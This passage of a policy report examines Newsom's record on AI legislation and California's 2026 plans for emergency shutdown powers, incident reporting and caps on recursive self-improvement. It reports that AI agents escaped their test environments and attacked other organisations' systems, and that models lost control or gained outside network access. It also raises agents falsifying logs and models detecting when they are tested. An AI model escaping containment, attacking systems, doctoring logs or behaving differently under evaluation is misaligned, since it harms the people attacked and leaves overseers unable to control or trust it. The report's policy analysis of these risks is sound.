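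Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage at a conference listening to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign the bill. With a bill like this, he said, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He was describing how badly the experts were divided, but the remark was unfortunate because his former advisers were lobbying him.

### Li's business interests

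When Newsom named Li to help lead the expert group, she was running World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company, and Lovely criticised Li for not mentioning this in her article against SB 1047. Olle called it "ironic" to entrust safety rules to people who had been outspoken against them, and doubted that anything meaningful would result.

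Li told Politico that it would be ironic to write safeguards "without involving the experts who are building in AI". She added that if a startup was a conflict of interest, so was the influence of the largest companies, which had the most say. This is a fair defence of her place in the group, but it does not excuse the failure to disclose an investor with a direct interest in the bill.

Opponents of SB 1047 had also accused Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, of a conflict of interest because he held equity in an AI company. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave the equity away, at a cost of about $20 million, but Li made no comparable gesture.

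If Newsom chose Li to block regulation, he did not succeed. Her group's draft urged lawmakers to plan for future risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), and its final report went further than SB 53 on outside assessment. The appointment did give companies another year without binding rules. But Olle's prediction was wrong, and the Economic Security Project, her organization's national parent, welcomed the resulting law in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025).

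### Whether companies shaped SB 53

On 24 September 2025, five days before he signed SB 53, Newsom discussed AI with former President Bill Clinton at the Clinton Global Initiative in New York. He said he had a bill on his desk that struck the right balance. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry", he said, adding that California was not doing things to the companies or necessarily for them. His office would not confirm which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), but ArcaMax identified it as SB 53.

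The first half of his claim is plainly true. AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) reported that supporters said SB 53 incorporated feedback from the industry and from Newsom's experts. Anthropic, the first major developer to endorse the law, said it formalized safety practices that many companies already followed voluntarily. A critic could cite the same statement against the law, because requiring what companies already do places little burden on them. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step".

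The evidence on the second half is mixed. The trade groups that opposed the bill also included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. AP reported that some technology companies wanted any such law to be federal. Newsom could have pleased them with another veto. Encode AI, a safety group that backed SB 1047, said it was proud to have worked with Wiener and Newsom on the new law, and Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". They may have been settling for what they could get. Companies had a good deal of influence over what the law required, but the trade groups failed to stop it.

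### His other AI decisions

Newsom's other decisions offer a better test than his motives on any one bill.

| Measure | Industry's position | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Children's online privacy, 2022 | NetChoice, a trade association, sued to block it | Signed |
| Human operators in driverless trucks, 2023 and 2024 | Opposed by prominent companies | Vetoed twice |
| Limits on addictive feeds for minors (SB 976), 2024 | NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it | Signed |
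| SB 1047, 2024 | Most large developers opposed it | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developers divided from trade groups | Signed |
| Limits on chatbots for children (AB 1064), 2025 | Trade groups opposed it | Vetoed |

The 17 AI bills Newsom signed in September 2024 included bans on political deepfakes and protections for performers' digital likenesses. He signed some of the deepfake bills on stage beside Benioff. His office cites such laws in his defence, and a spokesperson, Bob Salladay, said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry". But the number of bills is a poor measure of his independence, because most of them cost frontier developers far less than SB 1047 would have. That summer Newsom also joined a deal that replaced the news-payment bill with $250 million over five years for journalism and AI research. Taxpayers were to provide part of the money, and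 the total was a fraction of what the companies might have owed under the bill.

In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and extra safeguards for minors. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill was so broad that it might keep minors from using the technology at all. *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (California Governor's Office, 2025) also lists vetoes of SB 7, on automated decisions about workers, and SB 771, on social media companies' liability. In his SB 7 veto message, he accepted that employers could misuse automated decision systems but called the bill's notice requirements unfocused.

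Newsom handled the chatbot bills much as he had handled frontier models, rejecting the stricter measure and accepting a lighter one. Jeanne Kuang of CalMatters similarly wrote in December 2025 that he tended to sign bills whose advocates had negotiated with technology companies. The two children's laws in the table are exceptions. Newsom was angry enough about NetChoice's lawsuit that he complained directly to technology executives. Overall, he will defy the industry over harms that voters already recognise, but he usually sides with it when a bill would restrict which AI products companies can build or sell.

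Ambition explains Newsom's record less neatly than critics suggest, because it could account for almost anything he does, including both the veto and his later tougher line. Meta spent nearly $30 million on influencing California politics in 2025, including at least $4.6 million on lobbying, the most since it began lobbying there in 2010. Newsom signed SB 53 that year and took a tougher line in 2026. By then, voters had become alarmed, and 56 percent in an NBC poll cited by Walters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) accordingly treated his louder stance as presidential positioning.

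Newsom has not given up on the donors either. When asked in December 2026 about technology executives who had backed Trump, he said, "I'm for addition, not subtraction" (Political Wire, *Newsom Offers Big Tech CEOs a Way Back to Democrats*, 2026). The headline of Common Dreams' *'Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!'* (2026) came from a critic's reply.

### The charge that California over-regulates

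Federal officials and some investors make the opposite complaint. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that SB 1047 would deter investment and weaken America's lead. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked him for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

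Their best argument is that AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so one state's rules can impose costs on the whole country, and fifty states' rules could conflict. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised SB 53 but said that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". But the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would not have replaced those laws with comparable federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule the next month.

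Companies disagree on what should replace state rules. In the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, the policy writer Dean Ball described "internal conflict" within the industry and thought companies could most easily agree on a federal standard shielding developers from most liability. The industry also has influence in Washington. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), top White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government.

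Newsom has made a similar accusation against his critics in Washington. Referring to reports that Sacks and other investors stood to profit from Trump's AI policies, he spoke of "self-dealing" and said that technology leaders who make deals with Trump should meet "levels of ethics". He was gentler about executives who courted the president, calling their behaviour "fiduciary". As with Li, a financial interest is only a reason to check Sacks's arguments carefully. His worry about a patchwork of state laws holds up better than his claim that there is little to fear from AI.

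His replies on the substance have changed more. In June 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) attacked the federal moratorium mainly for threatening laws against AI-generated child pornography and scams, which are easier to defend in public than rules on frontier models. By December 2026, he was defending regulation itself. In *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*, McCormick (2026) quotes him calling California "the only game in town" and arguing that rules create trust, which he called "the coin of the realm". He also called the warning that regulation would let China win the AI race "bullshit", although he had given a similar warning about foreign competition in May 2024.

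## The 2026 order and the plan for emergency powers

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' websites and systems. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) also describes the panic after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans". President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

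Calls for a slowdown made it politically easier for Newsom to propose state power over AI models. Most large developers had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but now prominent executives were worried about the speed of their own industry, even if that did not mean they wanted a state government to have power over their models. Because some industry leaders had raised concerns first, Newsom's tougher line is weak evidence of his independence from the industry.

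### The September order

Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI in an interview with Politico that week. On 18 September he issued executive order N-9-26, which imposed no duty on developers. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but imposing new duties on private companies generally requires a law.

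The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. According to Kuang, Newsom wanted advice on how to

- place external safety evaluators at AI companies;
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks that companies already have to publish;
- require a "kill switch";
- make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

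Most of these requests addressed SB 53's lack of an audit requirement and its narrow incident-reporting rules. The kill switch and the outside checks also resembled duties in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

He also told agencies to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Independence matters because an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

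A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813, under which a state commission would write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would test whether an AI system complied with California law. The advanced standards would test whether it went substantially further and followed emerging best practice. The commission would designate some qualified auditors as independent verification organizations, which could judge systems against the advanced standards.

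The advanced standards are important because SB 53 sets a low minimum for frontier models. But a body that assesses models is of limited use if developers can decline the assessment. Newsom's request for advice on how to require verification suggests that existing laws did not require it.

### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency released its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and a group of outside experts. The Governor of California's announcement names four of them:

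- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI;
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body Newsom held up as a model in his veto message.

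According to the announcement's descriptions, none of the four currently holds a post at an AI developer, so the complaint critics made about Fei-Fei Li in 2024 applies less to them.

The agency's most basic recommendation is that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline safety standards. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 left most of the substance of those standards to developers. If the state wrote them, outside assessors could judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own commitments. The agency wants independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

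Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that companies' deadline for reporting most safety incidents would also fall from 15 days to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. Even SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours. Companies may not understand an incident within two days, particularly if agents have falsified their logs, so many first reports would be provisional. An early warning seems worth that, provided the law lets companies correct their reports without penalty.

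The wider definition of an incident could matter more than the deadline. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. If a new law covered events like these, the Office of Emergency Services would need enough staff to separate serious incidents from trivial ones.

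The agency proposes that every company develop a risk containment protocol for emergencies, a set of tested ways to restrict or stop a model at several levels. The state could order an immediate shutdown, which would take effect before a court reviewed the order. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown without a court. The attorney general would have had to ask for an injunction.

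The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more powerful successors with little or no human input. Each generation could speed up work on the next until people no longer understood or controlled the process. The agency wants companies to disclose more about their automated AI research. Unlike SB 1047, its proposal would give the state standby authority to cap that research if it creates a material risk of catastrophe.

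If the Legislature adopted the whole plan, California would have stronger powers over frontier models than SB 1047 would have given it. Legislators could still weaken the proposals, as they weakened SB 53 in 2025 by removing its audit requirement.

### The veto's complaints, two years later

Newsom's best-known complaint about SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. The 2026 report addresses this by extending its proposals to dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The announcement also promises baseline standards for "all AI developers".

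Depending on how legislators wrote the definition, this could cover the small biology model from the earlier example, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would cover. A law that lowered the compute threshold but kept SB 53's restriction to general-purpose models would still exclude it. If legislators dropped both the threshold and the restriction, the model's developer would have to meet the state's standards, accept outside testing and prepare a way to contain the model.

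The state would first have to identify which small models are dangerous. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone tests it, and testing every small model would be expensive and mostly pointless. Legislators could instead require an assessment when a model was trained on particular kinds of data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, or when early tests revealed a worrying ability. They would have to choose such triggers to turn Newsom's 2024 complaint into a workable rule.

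Emergency shutdown would also be least effective against small models. A large model usually needs a data center, which its operator can switch off, but a small one may run on an ordinary computer. Once the developer has published its weights, neither the developer nor the state can recall every copy. Testing the biology model before release would be much more useful than ordering a shutdown afterwards.

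Newsom had also wanted rules to reflect how people use a system, but the announcement's proposals do not base a company's duties on whether its system is used in high-risk settings. Standards for all AI companies could burden the developer of a simple customer-service tool more than SB 1047 would have, unless the basic tier required very little.

The plan fits better with his demand for evidence and adaptable rules. By September 2026, loss of control was no longer only a hypothetical risk. A standby cap is also adaptable in that the state would use it only if the evidence got worse. But SB 1047 would have put precautions in place before that evidence arrived, so the incidents support the new plan more than they support the veto.

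### From "kill switch" to "emergency brake"

On 1 December, Newsom made an unannounced appearance at a Politico event in San Francisco, where he took a question about recursive self-improvement. He said the industry had talked about a kill switch for years, but "No one can find it". His administration, he said, had wanted to "stress test" the idea. McCormick quotes him as preferring an emergency brake that could "throttle and then ultimately can slow down, create a speed bump of sorts".

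The new term is more accurate in some ways. A company runs many copies of a model at once, and stopping all of them could itself cause harm if a hospital or a power company was using the model. A gradual response lets people match the restriction to the danger. If an agent began attacking outside websites, for example, its developer might first cut off its internet access, then stop similar agents, and shut down the underlying model only if those steps failed.

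Newsom's doubt about whether a switch exists applies mainly to models that have escaped their developer's control. SB 1047's shutdown duty required only switching off a company's own servers, which is a much more ordinary task. Although the term is now "emergency brake", the report still calls for power to order an immediate shutdown, the harshest option. The new term may simply sound less alarming to the industry and to voters.

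Newsom has said little publicly about why he now supports ideas he once vetoed. On 1 December he attributed the kill switch to the industry, although the Legislature had sent him a bill with a shutdown duty in 2024. In his statement on the November report, he did not mention SB 1047. He said California was updating its framework "to move as quickly as technology evolves", and he blamed Trump for leaving oversight to the companies. Nick Maduros, his Government Operations secretary, was more direct, saying "recent events" had made more oversight urgently necessary.

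Newsom presents the new policy as a continuation of the old one. He told the San Francisco audience that he believed in rules "for risk-taking, not recklessness". He had used almost the same words at Dreamforce in 2024 to criticize SB 1047 and warn about excessive regulation, but in 2026 he used them to support a plan for emergency powers. The most charitable explanation is that new evidence changed his mind about shutdown duties, but he has not plainly said so.

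### Objections to the plan

Testing is part of the technical problem. A containment protocol that fails in an emergency could be worse than none if officials were relying on it, so the agency wants someone to verify each protocol in advance. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek, compared a mandatory kill switch to a mandatory fire extinguisher, although people already know that fire extinguishers work. A drill might not show how an AI system would behave in a real emergency because, as the 2025 working group noted, models can often detect when they are being tested. Verification would still catch simpler failures, such as a company not knowing where all its agents were running.

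Shutdown orders raise a question of due process, the constitutional requirement that government act fairly before taking someone's property or liberty. Under the plan, officials could halt a product worth billions of dollars before a judge heard the company's side. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that officials "deem dangerous". Officials could misjudge a system or use the power against a company they disliked.

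American courts allow some emergency action without a prior hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a city's power to destroy food it judged unfit to eat, because the owner could sue afterwards. An AI system in the middle of a cyberattack is a comparable emergency, since a hearing a week later might be useless. The case for acting before a hearing is much weaker when officials only expect a model to become dangerous. A good statute would therefore define an emergency narrowly, give the company a hearing within days and make the order expire unless a court extended it.

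The plan would also have to specify who decides when to use the powers. The governor's announcement gives them to "the state", which could mean the governor, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services. An elected official may have political motives, while an emergency office may lack the expertise to judge a frontier model within hours. But existing remedies are slow. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the summer's attack, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. A lawsuit filed months later may deter other companies, but it comes too late to stop the attack.

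The other legal dispute is with the federal government. Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a shutdown order would be an obvious target because it could cut off users across the country. California can cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were outside California. That ruling supports the state's power over what companies sell in California. It gives less support to an order to stop a model running in a Texas data center, and an order affecting a model that federal agencies used would be harder still to defend.

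Newsom replies that Washington has left a gap. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he asked Congress and Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal shutdown power would make more sense than separate powers in fifty states, but until Congress creates one, California is better placed to act than most states.

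Some supporters think the plan is too cautious. The grassroots campaign AI Special Session wants the recommendations to become law but objects to the report's sentence "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". It argues that by the time the danger of automated AI research is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a serious problem for any standby power, which works only if officials notice the danger in time. But an immediate cap could hold back safety research, which the same automated methods could speed up. The disclosure rules may be the most urgent part of the proposal, because without them the state could not enforce a cap or judge when to impose it.

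### The position in December 2026

As of 7 December, the November proposals were still recommendations and would need legislation to gain legal force. Newsom had considered calling a special session, since laws passed in one could take effect sooner than those passed in a regular session. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner", he said at a Sacramento Press Club event on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A governor can summon legislators but cannot make them pass anything, and legislative leaders had not publicly committed to a session.

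By 1 December a session under Newsom looked unlikely. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that, with a new Legislature due to be sworn in on 7 December, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was more likely to call one if he thought it necessary. Newsom instead promised another executive order for the following week. It would have agencies begin administrative work early so that they could "hit the ground running" once a bill became law. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job so that "we can land the damn plane". Agencies can plan and draft rules before a bill passes, but they cannot enforce duties that the Legislature has not created, and Becerra could withdraw the order.

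He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. On 7 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Bonta among its sponsors. Focal News reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers could devote to recursive self-improvement. These developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and to publish monthly reports that independent evaluators would verify. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. The cost of independent evaluation was still unsettled.

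Becker's bill goes further than Newsom's report, which would hold the cap in reserve. But the bill limits only the share of a company's computing power used for self-improvement research, so that research could still grow as the company added chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this work, or 40,000 if it doubled its total. The quarterly reviews would let the state lower the percentage as companies grew. However, companies would have a strong incentive to classify the work as something else.

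Becerra takes office in January. He has called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and pledged to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The pledge did not include a cap on automated AI research, but his campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, promises guardrails against harms that could emerge when AI "accelerates dangerous capabilities or operates beyond human oversight". The guardrails would follow a process that has input from industry but is "not captured by it".
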